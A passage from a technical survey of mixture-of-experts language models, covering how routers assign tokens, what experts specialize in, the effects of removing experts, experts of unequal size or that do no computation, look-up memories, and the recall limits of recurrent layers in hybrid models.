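The evidence for the second proposition is weaker. In gpt-oss-20b, trained with a balancing loss, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers. After layer 11, however, the router scores stop becoming more alike, and the router gives less weight to the direction the hidden states share. DeepSeek V2 Lite, also trained with a balancing loss, shows similar suppression of this direction. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, trained without a balancing loss, don't show it, but they were also trained with Muon instead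 of AdamW. The choice of optimizer itself changes the hidden states, so the balancing loss alone may not explain the difference.

Ahrac and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two models from the same starting weights, one with a balancing loss and a small penalty on large scores, the other with adjustable biases. Similarity between router rows, where 1 means the same direction, averaged about 0.6 with the balancing loss and between 0.13 and 0.32 with biases. The balancing loss gives every row a gradient on every token, so all rows can pick up the same average hidden state. This is compatible with the second proposition, since a component that all rows share raises every score equally.

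### Hidden states adapt to the router

The geometric account predicts which tokens will share an expert, but not which expert that will be, because experts of the same design are interchangeable. It also takes the hidden states as given, although training changes them along with the router.

On multilingual text, Fan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 9.91 with a learned router, 9.81 with a router frozen at its random starting values, and 11.75 with one randomized again at every step. The frozen router can't adapt to the hidden states, but the layers before it can learn to produce hidden states that it sorts usefully among the experts.

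*Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) found signs of this adaptation. It removed the router and used a few fixed positions in the hidden state directly as scores, one per expert. These models performed about as well as models with learned routers. After training, the positions used for routing separated tokens by expert much more clearly than random other positions did. The positions were chosen arbitrarily, so the geometry had adapted to the routing rule. In a model with a learned router, the geometry and the router probably shape each other.

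Even with the hidden states fixed, the main directions don't determine every choice of expert. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. When several experts are nearly tied, small differences in score can change which ones are chosen.

Ahrac and colleagues tested how much of a learned router's work is sorting tokens by similarity. They replaced each of the router's rows with a running average of the hidden states its expert had received, and sent each token to the experts whose averages were most similar to it, again adjusting for load. Perplexity on the training data rose from 15.01 to 15.40, with the largest increases on rare words and on tokens between clusters. Similarity thus accounts for most of what the router contributes, but the averages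 depend on which tokens each expert received earlier.

### Fixed tables and random choices

Routing can also ignore the hidden state. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) used a fixed table, set before training, to assign each vocabulary entry to one of 64 experts. They compared several such tables with a learned router on text from online discussions.

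| How the layer picks an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (ordinary layer) | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Random table | 23.22 |
| Random table, balanced by word frequency | 23.16 |
| Similar words together | 23.90 |
| Similar words spread over all experts | 23.17 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |

The random table beat the learned router. Assigning similar words to the same expert did worse than scattering them across experts, although uneven group sizes may explain part of that difference. Learned routing was slightly better when the model had five expert layers with 16 experts each. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that still uses fixed tables in its first few expert layers.

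An expert can learn to handle almost any set of tokens, as long as the set stays fixed. In Mohamud and colleagues' experiments, perplexity on a test of predicting the last word of a passage was 19.3 with a learned router and 20.1 with a frozen random one. With a new random choice each time, it was 35.0, worse than the 31.6 of a model without experts.

Learning to route can still speed up training. In *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), small transformers with four experts and a trained router learned modular addition in all five runs, typically after about 10,000 passes through the data. With frozen random routing, four of five runs succeeded, typically after about 27,500 passes, and the fifth was still at chance accuracy after 40,000.

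### Does the best expert get the token?

Of all these forces, only the feedback loop responds to how well an expert performs, and the expert acquires that ability by being selected, so ability can't explain the initial choice. Later, the router compares experts only indirectly, because the loss measures only the route it took. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the routing in four trained models by trying other sets of experts that needed the same amount of computation. The router's preferences matched the quality of the routes on tokens that the models predicted confidently, but they were a poor guide to quality on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, where the router missed better routes.

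Finding similar tokens in the same expert doesn't support the efficiency argument either, because a linear router groups similar hidden states whether or not that saves weight norm. Ordinary training can also produce a worse grouping than necessary. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) added a training term that rewarded the router for putting examples with similar gradients in the same expert. This raised accuracy by about one percentage point over ordinary training across five mixtures of text-classification tasks. Balancing losses evened out the load further but left each expert's gradients about as mixed across tasks as before.

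## What do experts in large language models specialize in?

Routers tend to send similar hidden states to the same experts, but tokens that share an expert could come from texts on the same subject, be the same word, or need the same operation. Researchers have found evidence for all three. Others report a core of experts that every subject uses, or experts with several unrelated roles. Some of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because the researchers measured different things.

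### Subjects and words

The simplest way to find out is to run several kinds of text through a model and compare which experts the router picks. *OLMoE* (2024) does this for an open model of the same name, which has 16 layers and uses 8 of 64 experts in each. In layer 7, computer code and scientific papers often activate the same experts, while expert 3 is among the three most active on books. It also favors words for family members, which are far more common in books than in code, so an expert that appears to specialize in a subject may be responding to its vocabulary. Other experts in the layer favor place names, or connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore". According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who proposed the geometric account of routing, DeepSeek's report on its V3 model also shows different subjects activating different experts.

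*OpenMoE* (2024) reports much less specialization by subject. One expert received slightly more code and another slightly more text from books, but most showed no such difference, and different programming languages did not go to different experts. Specialization was clearer for natural languages and for mathematics, and strongest for single tokens, some of which went to the same few experts whatever the context. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) quotes the developers of Mixtral, who saw no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic".

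Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts specialize so little because they started out as copies of one trained network. They think OpenMoE's token assignments are fixed because the model wasn't trained enough. They also tested gpt-oss-20b on the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. The first layer routed the word to mostly the same experts both times, but later layers routed it to increasingly different ones. Models can also differ widely on the same measure. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares each expert's average routing weight on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts had a measurable preference for one language, while in a Nemotron model about a quarter did.

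An early study, *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022), examined a language model with an encoder and a decoder. Some encoder experts specialized in punctuation, articles, proper names or numbers, but the decoder experts showed no comparable pattern. The researchers suspected that the training task was the cause, because the decoder only filled in short gaps and so handled fewer and less varied tokens at a time. Later models show that decoder experts can specialize, which fits this explanation. OLMoE, gpt-oss and most other recent language models have only a decoder, and many of their experts have clear preferences. But because these models have no encoder, they don't show whether encoder experts would still specialize more than decoder experts in the same model.

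### Narrow operations

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialize in narrow operations. They first compared neurons in 12 models, some with experts and some without. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, using only 1 to 64 neurons. A single neuron in an expert was often enough to detect a concept, whereas ordinary layers usually needed several. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token. Part of the advantage may come from the method, because the researchers picked the best expert in the best layer, which gave models with experts many more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

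Next, a language model read the 20 passages where an expert's output was strongest and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's role. One OLMoE expert in layer 15 closes LaTeX brackets, another in layer 4 continues patent documents, and a Qwen3 expert completes the names of Iranian administrative districts. A second language model used each description to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were active. For most descriptions, its F1 score was above 0.8.

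Herbst and colleagues also wrote new prompts to trigger the described roles. For example, "the elephant in the" should activate an expert that completes idioms and make it promote the word "room". On matching prompts, the intended expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time. This shows what the expert adds to the output, but not whether the model could predict the word without it.

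To compare broad and narrow specialization, one study sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of related tokens and measured how far the tokens each expert promoted differed from the layer's average. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and the study concluded that experts perform specific tasks rather than cover whole subjects. However, some of that gap is automatic. An expert that promotes only words about bees may look average in how often it promotes words about nature, but very unusual in how often it promotes words about insects. When the fine clusters subdivide the coarse ones, the measure can never be lower for the fine clusters.

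### Several roles in one expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert has many narrow, mostly unrelated roles. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a hidden state from a few of many thousands of features. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled one coherent domain, its features should fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The average was 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One cluster is a strict standard, since a field like medicine could cover several, but some combinations are hard to explain as one field, such as the C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices that one expert responded to.

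Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's weights with little interference, and load balancing over only a few sequences scatters text on one subject across experts. Neither cause involves a shared computation, which the efficiency argument would require, and it is hard to see what computation spices and code directives would share.

They also tested how well each method's descriptions predict routing. On OLMoE, descriptions produced with Herbst and colleagues' method had an average F1 of 0.31, compared with 0.60 for descriptions based on several features. The low figure doesn't contradict the earlier scores above 0.8, because the tests differ in two ways:

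- **The mix of examples.** In the earlier test, half of the passages were positive, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. In the later test 15% were positive, and the same strategy would score 0.26.
- **The choice of positive examples.** The earlier test used passages on which the expert had its strongest output. The later one used any passage with a token routed to the expert.

"Closes LaTeX brackets" can therefore accurately describe an expert's strongest outputs but not apply to most of the tokens it receives. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the earlier method's descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero on the later test.

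The number of experts also limits how narrow a role can be. Layers typically have between 8 and 128 experts, and text contains far more narrow topics than that, so many topics have to share an expert. *OLMoE* reports stronger vocabulary specialization in its own model, which has 64 experts per layer, than in Mixtral, which has 8. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses extremely small, rank-1 experts, each of which can add only multiples of one fixed vector to the hidden state. These experts develop clear roles that one can read from that vector, partly because an expert with a single output direction has little room for a second role.

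### A core that every subject uses

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked at groups of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and listed the experts with the highest average routing weight for each domain. They compared the lists for each pair of domains by dividing

(number of experts on both lists) / (number of experts on either list)

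The average overlap between two domains' lists of experts was about 0.87 in all three models. If each list has eight experts, sharing seven gives an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, and sharing all eight gives 1, so two domains differed by less than one expert on average. In each layer, a "standing committee" of one to five experts ranked high in nearly every domain and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated committee members, while technical terms were spread over many experts.

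By default, however, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever their subject, so the router may have received nearly the same hidden state each time. The committee's large share of the routing weight also suggests that the result does not apply to all tokens. Three of OLMoE's 64 experts received 44% of the weight in the last layer, compared with about 5% if all experts were used equally. OLMoE was trained with a load-balancing loss, which encourages equal use. The format of the questions isn't the whole explanation, because the same procedure also found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. Those committees received between 12% and 66% of the weight in the layers reported.

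Counts over whole texts show more variation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixtures of experts. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together made up at least 80% of the selections, then compared the lists with the same formula. The lists for different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by only about 60%, about as much as the lists for one model's solutions to different problems. The overlap was much higher for two solutions to the same problem by the same model. Expert use therefore depended on which model wrote the text as well as on the problem. Since all the texts were mathematics, we can't tell from this result whether mathematics has its own experts.

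Routing can also change when a model goes from processing a prompt to generating text. In the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts. Once the model began answering the question, the active experts diverged from those for the passage. Analyzing only the prompts would have shown a common core of experts and missed this change.

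### Neurons inside experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured individual neurons, of which each OLMoE expert has 1,024. They used six models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each came both as running text and as multiple-choice questions, and the ninth group was code. For each group, a neuron's score was

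√(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activation)²) × length of its output vector

This measures the neuron's total contribution. The researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, separately for two halves of each group's documents. The two halves of a group shared 58 to 74% of their top neurons, while different groups shared 15 to 24%.

How often each expert was used does not fully explain these differences. If it did, the neurons within an expert would rank in the same order for every group, and different groups would share 29 to 49% of their top neurons. The actual overlap was well below that in every model. One expert can therefore use some of its neurons for mathematics and others for medicine. Counting by expert combines the two, so the expert seems not to specialize in any subject.

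Experts still specialize by subject, but less clearly. In OLMoE, some neurons were selected for only one subject group. About 17% of experts contained a disproportionate share of a given group's neurons. These experts received 30% of the router's selections on that group's text, compared with 17% on the other groups' text.

To separate subject from vocabulary, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in every group. In OLMoE, the overlap between different groups rose from 24% to 48%, which shows that token identity matters. The overlap between two halves of the same group also rose, from 74% to 86%. The gap between same-group and different-group overlap shrank by about a quarter in OLMoE and by 9 to 18% in the other models. The remaining gap must come from context, since the words were the same.

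This control covers only the 6 to 11 distinct tokens that occurred in every group. They made up 9 to 16% of the text but were probably very common tokens, such as punctuation and short function words, so the control can't show how much the routing of technical terms depends on the terms themselves. Context also includes format as well as subject. Running text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons. Among texts in the same format, however, neurons still differed clearly between subjects.

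The roles of neurons also keep changing after those of experts have largely settled. Between neighboring checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining, the ranking of experts by importance typically had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for neurons. An expert's function may therefore change during training even when routing is stable.

### What happens when experts are removed

None of these measurements of routing or activity shows that a model needs a particular expert. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether common statistics predict the effect of removing one. At 200 token positions in each layer, they ranked the active experts by a statistic, such as how often the router uses each expert overall. They silenced the top-ranked expert, then the bottom-ranked one, and compared the effects on the loss. They made 60 such comparisons, covering four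 statistics and five layers in each of three models. The top-ranked expert did not matter reliably more in any of them. Ranking experts instead by their routing weight on the specific token worked in one case, the last layer of OLMoE.

Many experts are dispensable on a given token. OLMoE activates eight experts per token in each layer, and Engmann and colleagues silenced the seven with the highest weights, one layer at a time. In the layers they tested among the first 10 of the model's 16, the loss rose by less than 0.083 on average, equivalent to a drop of about 8% in the probability of the correct token. In the last layer it rose by 0.431, equivalent to a drop of about 35%. These are averages over ordinary text, so they could hide the loss of a rare skill. The other layers and token positions were intact and could have compensated for the silenced experts.

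Removing experts throughout a text can do much more damage. Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the standing committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer. But the model also left more than a third of the questions unanswered, up from 3%, which suggests that it broke down generally. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with removing random or equally busy experts.

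The effect also depends on the text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, choosing them by their use on a single paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts, but substantially on text that included the model's answers.

Testing a particular skill requires selecting experts for that skill. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) selects experts for single factual questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Removing the experts selected for a question disrupted its answer significantly more often than removing random experts. Removing experts selected for a different question disrupted the answer only 2 to 3% more often than random removal, so the effect was fairly specific. However, the method failed on many questions, and it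 worked much less well when the model answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages, possibly because such facts are stored in several places.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, amplified experts instead. In each of ten models, they picked the expert that seemed most specific to mathematics and tripled its routing weight. Scores on a sample of mathematics questions rose by 3 to 45%. This shows that the expert can influence mathematical answers, but amplifying an arbitrary expert would have been a better control than the unmodified model they used.

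Removing neurons across many experts caused the largest losses of particular skills. Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons in each layer with the highest scores for one group of text, then tested the models on the same subject. The table compares the resulting test scores, in percent, with those after removing a random 10%, for the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and for OLMoE.

| Test | Model | Intact | Random neurons removed | Subject's top neurons removed |
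|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen3.5 | 98.2 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | OLMoE | 37.2 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen3.5 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | OLMoE | 68.2 | 54.4 | 0.0 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | Qwen3.5 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 37.4 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | OLMoE | 37.4 | 34.6 | 24.2 |

These neurons were clearly necessary, but the skills may not be confined to them. The removed sets included neurons important for several subjects, and the researchers tested each damaged model only on the matching subject, so a model that can no longer program might also have lost mathematics and Chinese. Scores can also mislead. Removing medical neurons from an older Qwen model raised its score on a medical test from 14.6% to 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions, while the damaged one mostly answered "yes"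 or "no".

The Chinese exams provide some evidence that the damage is specific. The table's figures are for neurons selected on Chinese multiple-choice questions, the same format as the exams. When the researchers instead removed the top neurons for Chinese running text from Qwen3.5, its score fell only from 84.4% to 76.8%. Both sets had the same number of neurons, all with high scores on Chinese text, so most of the difference came from the format of the text used to select them.

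## Do components that differ in size or kind receive the work that suits them?

When all experts in a layer are the same size, they all use the same amount of computation, so we can't tell from the routing whether training matches work to the computation it needs. Some mixtures of experts combine large and small experts, or include experts that do no computation. Their designers usually hope that easy tokens will go to the experts that compute less and hard tokens to those that compute more, but an ordinary loss doesn't reward the router for saving computation.

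### Large and small experts

In *HMoE*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained language models with eight experts per layer, with relative sizes of 9, 11, 13 and so on up to 23. When they used only the prediction loss, the router used the large experts most and rarely used the small ones, and the model did no better than one with experts of equal size. They attribute the imbalance to the greater ability of large experts. Learning speed may also have contributed, since an expert with more neurons can usually change its output faster, and the router then sends it more tokens. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

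A load-balancing loss did not stop the preference for large experts, so the researchers multiplied each expert's term in it by the expert's width, hᵢ, to obtain a penalty on parameters:

L = N · (f₁h₁P₁ + f₂h₂P₂ + … + f_N h_N P_N)

As in the load-balancing loss, fᵢ and Pᵢ measure how much the router uses expert i. Training adds 0.1 times this penalty to the prediction loss. A router trained on the penalty alone would settle where f times h is the same for every expert, so the smallest expert would receive 23/9 (about 2.6) times as many tokens as the largest. The formula doesn't include token difficulty. But the penalty for using a large expert is the same on every token, while the improvement in prediction varies, so the large expert is worth using only where it improves prediction a lot.

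With the penalty, the router used small experts more and large ones less as training went on, and the model improved. Among models with 3 billion parameters that used two experts per token, the version with unequal experts averaged 45.9% on six tests and the version with equal experts averaged 45.6%, for the same total training computation. The unequal version used 0.70 billion parameters per token and the equal version used 0.77 billion. The difference was larger when the router could choose how many experts to use, with the unequal version scoring 46.5% with 0.68 billion parameters per token and the equal version scoring 45.6% with 1.23 billion. All runs used the same random seed, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

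The evidence that hard tokens went to large experts is limited. Wang and colleagues show a few example tokens and state that the pattern holds generally. In these examples, the more complex tokens activated large experts more often. In another version, which performed worst, each expert was twice the size of the one before, with relative sizes from 1 to 128. The router rarely used the smallest experts despite the penalty, probably because they were too small to be useful.

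Mixing expert sizes may not improve performance. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) carried out over 2,000 training runs and found that layers with two sizes of expert performed about as well as layers made entirely of one size or the other, or somewhere in between. But they fixed how many experts of each size a token uses, so the study doesn't test where a router without that constraint would send tokens.

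*Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (Cook, Akarca and colleagues, 2025) tests the role of compute more directly in a small controlled experiment. The researchers trained networks on 82 short decision tasks. Each of three layers could use a recurrent network with 16 neurons, one with 32, or a connection that skipped the layer. They defined the compute used by each choice as the square of its number of neurons (256, 1,024 or 0), weighted by the router. They trained 20 networks in each of three ways and checked whether different networks used their capacity for the same tasks.

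| Added to the loss | Average correlation between networks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 |
| The cost | 0.15 |
| The cost divided by the current loss on the task | 0.71 |

Differences in size alone therefore did not produce a repeatable division of work. In the version that worked best, the penalty for using the same expert is ten times as large on a task with a loss of 0.1 as on a task with a loss of 1, so the network is penalized less for using large experts on tasks it still does badly. The allocation followed the penalty, but Cook and colleagues had effectively made the penalty depend on task difficulty as well as expert size.

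Networks could also depend heavily on experts with small routing weights. In networks trained without the added penalty, blocking every expert that contributed less than 2.5% of a layer's output reduced accuracy from 98.2% to about 16%. Randomly silencing weakly used experts during training made the networks much less dependent on them, but reduced accuracy with no experts blocked to about 86%.

### Experts that do nothing

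*MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave language models three kinds of expert that do little or no computation. A zero expert outputs zero, a copy expert returns its input, and a constant expert mixes its input with a learned vector. The router picks two experts per token, so a token can use two, one or no ordinary experts.

A factor τ in the load-balancing loss sets how often the router picks these free experts. The loss multiplies only the free experts' terms by τ, so at balance a free expert receives 1/τ times as many tokens as an ordinary one. With 16 ordinary and 4 free experts, ordinary experts should receive 16τ/(16τ + 4) of the router's choices. A limit on how many tokens each expert may accept enforces the same proportions. The table shows results for models with a billion parameters. The averages cover eight tests and leave out a yes-or-no test on which the model without free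 experts scored only 41.2%.

| τ | Intended share for ordinary experts | Time spent on experts (ms) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29% | 289 | 43.9 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 385 | 44.5 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 470 | 45.4 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 500 | 46.1 |
| 1.00 | 80% | 530 | 46.5 |
| No free experts | 100% | 611 | 45.8 |

Among the models with free experts, more computation always gave a higher score. Models with a few free experts still scored higher than the ordinary model, perhaps because the constant experts add something useful.

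Within the share that τ allows, the router assigned more ordinary experts to some tokens than to others. In a larger model designed to average 1.5 ordinary experts per token, the verb "touch" used 1.77, most nouns used 1.5 to 1.7, and word fragments such as "pper" usually used fewer than 1.5. The pattern was less clear for whole tasks. The harder version of a science test used more ordinary experts than the easier version, but Jin and colleagues note that simpler tasks did not always use fewer.

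Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 560 billion parameters whose free experts copy their input. Without an explicit constraint, such models underuse the free experts, as one would expect from an ordinary loss. Meituan therefore gives the ordinary experts adjustable biases, which change in proportion to the distance from a target instead of by a fixed amount:

change in bias = μ · (target share of choices − actual share)

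where μ sets the size of the adjustment. In a smaller test model, the router picked 12 experts per token and the target was 8 ordinary ones, which left 4 choices for the free experts. This model reached a lower loss than one that always used 8 ordinary experts, although both did the same amount of computation on average. In LongCat-Flash itself, the average also stayed within 1% of 8, but the standard deviation between tokens grew to about 3. A balancing loss with the same target helped keep the load even within small batches.

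In the first layer of LongCat-Flash, function words, numbers and punctuation received less computation. The pattern was weaker in the last layer, where Meituan suspects the amount depends more on how hard the next token is to predict. But English text received more computation than mathematical text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that difficulty alone determines the amount.

Another way to set the share is to copy the free expert's score. In *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026), a single free expert outputs zero and its score enters the ranking M times. If the router picks four experts and the free expert's score ranks third, then with M of at least 2 its copies fill the last two places, and the token uses only two ordinary experts. The free expert's score then works as a threshold that an ordinary expert's score has to exceed.

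In all these designs, the engineers decide how much computation the model saves overall, and training decides on which tokens to save it.

### A memory for fixed phrases

Components can also differ in what they do. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added a look-up memory called Engram to DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. For each position in a text, a fixed formula turns the last two and the last three tokens into addresses in large tables of learned vectors. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the hidden state to set a number between 0 and 1, which scales the vectors before the network adds them in. Each token retrieves the same number of vectors however large the tables are, so a larger memory adds parameters but almost no computation.

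Cheng and colleagues held total parameters and computation per token constant while varying the split of inactive parameters between experts and a memory for word sequences. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 when about 80% of the inactive parameters went to experts. With only 40% for experts, the model did about as well as with experts alone. The best split was similar in a model with 5.7 billion parameters. The memory evidently complements the experts, but the researchers set the split themselves, so the result doesn't show that training would produce the best one.

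They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one with 72 selectable experts per layer and one with 55 experts and a memory. The memory helped less on factual recall than on some other skills. It raised scores from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. After further training on long texts, the model with the memory found several items in one text with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the model without it.

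Cheng and colleagues explain these gains by arguing that the memory relieves early layers of recalling fixed phrases. They cite an earlier analysis of how a language model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", layers 1 and 2 represented the country, layers 4 and 5 a royal title, and only layer 6 the person. A look-up could provide such information at once. Two measurements support this account:

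- They converted the hidden state after each layer into a prediction, using the model's final output layer. With the memory, early layers were already closer to the final prediction.
- They compared hidden states at the ends of names. Layer 5 of the model with a memory was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without one.

Both results would also fit a memory that provides useful information early without taking over any particular job. The gate's behavior is more specific evidence, since it opened at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". However, the model has eight gate values per token, and the researchers showed the ones that best matched such phrases.

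They also switched off the memory in the trained model, which then kept only 29% of its original score on TriviaQA but 93% on a Chinese reading test where the answer is in the text. Recalling facts therefore depends much more on the memory than reading does. But the rest of the network had never run without the memory, and the researchers acknowledge that this mismatch can add noise, so they analyzed only factual and reading tests, which gave the clearest results.

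Cheng and colleagues trained the memory's tables with five times the usual learning rate and no weight decay, and both choices favored storing the facts in the memory. The facts can't have ended up there to save computation, because the loss didn't penalize computation. Training the memory at the normal rate, or with the same weight decay as the experts, could separate the effects of learning rate and weight decay.

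A memory module may not work by retrieving stored content. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) adapts the design to a model that generates images piece by piece. Its tests, which included swapping the retrieved content and training with a table of fixed random noise, suggest that the module mostly serves as an extra gated path through the network and that the learned table adds little. Images may have fewer recurring patterns worth storing than text does, so the result may not hold for language models, but the noise test would be useful for them too. *NGM* (2026) lists several language models with similar memories, including LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

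### Do extra experts store facts or help with reasoning?

Adding experts gives a model more parameters with almost no extra computation per token, which should help more with storing facts than with reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing mixtures of experts with dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

In the memorization test, the models learned phone books of up to 3 million made-up names and numbers. The size of the largest phone book a model could recall with over 90% accuracy depended on the model's total number of parameters, whether or not most of them were inactive. A mixture with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the reasoning test, the models had to find the shortest path between two points in new networks of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, while making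 a dense model wider consistently improved its accuracy.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that this difference exists in one-layer models. Ignoring constants and logarithms, memorizing n random examples takes about n/K + Km active parameters, where K is the number of experts and m is the length of the hidden state. For a million examples, 100 experts and a hidden state of 100 numbers, that is 20,000 active parameters, compared with about a million in a dense model. The reasoning problem was to decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a graph. Attention has to condense the whole graph into a vector, which is all that the experts receive. If the vector is too short to hold the necessary information, adding experts can't recover it.

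The contrast also appeared in models trained on ordinary text and mathematics. Scores on factual questions depended mainly on total parameters, but the mixtures did worse than dense models of the same total size on commonsense and mathematical problems. Larger mixtures also had a wider gap than dense models between their scores on math problems from the training data and their scores on new ones, which suggests that they memorized more.

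The evidence is less clear on how mixture-of-experts and dense models compare when they predict text equally well. Jelassi and colleagues found that, in this case, mixtures knew more facts and reasoned about as well as dense models. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* that among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation reasoned better. They also found that reasoning suffers if a model has too many parameters for its amount of training data, whereas memorization keeps improving with more parameters.

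These comparisons concern whole models, so they don't prove that the phone numbers are stored in the experts. In the path problem, the limit is also on whether the model can solve it at all, not how efficiently, because extra experts can't make up for information that attention has already lost.

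## Where does retrieval end up when attention and recurrence are combined?

Hybrid models provide a sharper test of localization than mixtures of large and small experts, because their two kinds of layer differ in what they can store. When a text contains more exact items than a recurrent layer's fixed-size state can hold, only attention, which keeps every earlier token available, can retrieve them all. Exact retrieval should therefore end up in attention, and researchers have tested this prediction on more than a dozen trained hybrids.

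### Two kinds of memory

For each token, both kinds of layer compute a key k (what the token can be found by), a value v (the content to pass on) and a query q (what to compare with earlier keys). Leaving out scaling constants, an attention layer at position t outputs

o_t = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_t v_t

where the weights a₁ to a_t are a softmax over the products of the current query with each key. The layer needs every earlier key and value for this, so its memory, the KV cache, grows with the text.

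Linear attention is the simplest recurrent layer of this family. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, write it as

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t = (q_t·k₁)v₁ + … + (q_t·k_t)v_t

The state S is a fixed-size matrix. Each token adds its key and value to the same entries, so the stored items begin to overlap.

Suppose three items have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values 5, 2 and 7. Linear attention multiplies each key by its value and adds the results, which gives the state (9.2, 7.6). The query (1, 0) then returns 9.2 instead of 5, because the third key resembles the first. Softmax attention with the query (10, 0) computes scores of 10, 0 and 6 and returns 5.04. A longer query makes the softmax more selective, but in linear attention it only scales up the wrong answer. Newer recurrent layers let old contents decay,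 or use the delta rule, which subtracts what the state already returns for a new key from the new value before storing it. With the delta rule, the example returns about 6.4, which is closer to 5 but still wrong.

### How much a fixed state can hold

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, give a counting argument for the limit. A model reads a string of L symbols from an alphabet of D symbols and must then repeat it. There are D^L possible strings, but a state of b bits has only 2^b settings. Once the string has ended, the model's output depends only on that setting, so two strings that lead to the same setting get the same output. On random strings, accuracy can therefore be at most

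2^b / D^L

A recurrent model's state needs about 1,410 bits to copy even half of all 300-letter strings, and this requirement grows in proportion to string length. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) proves a similar lower bound for exact recall in any recurrent model.

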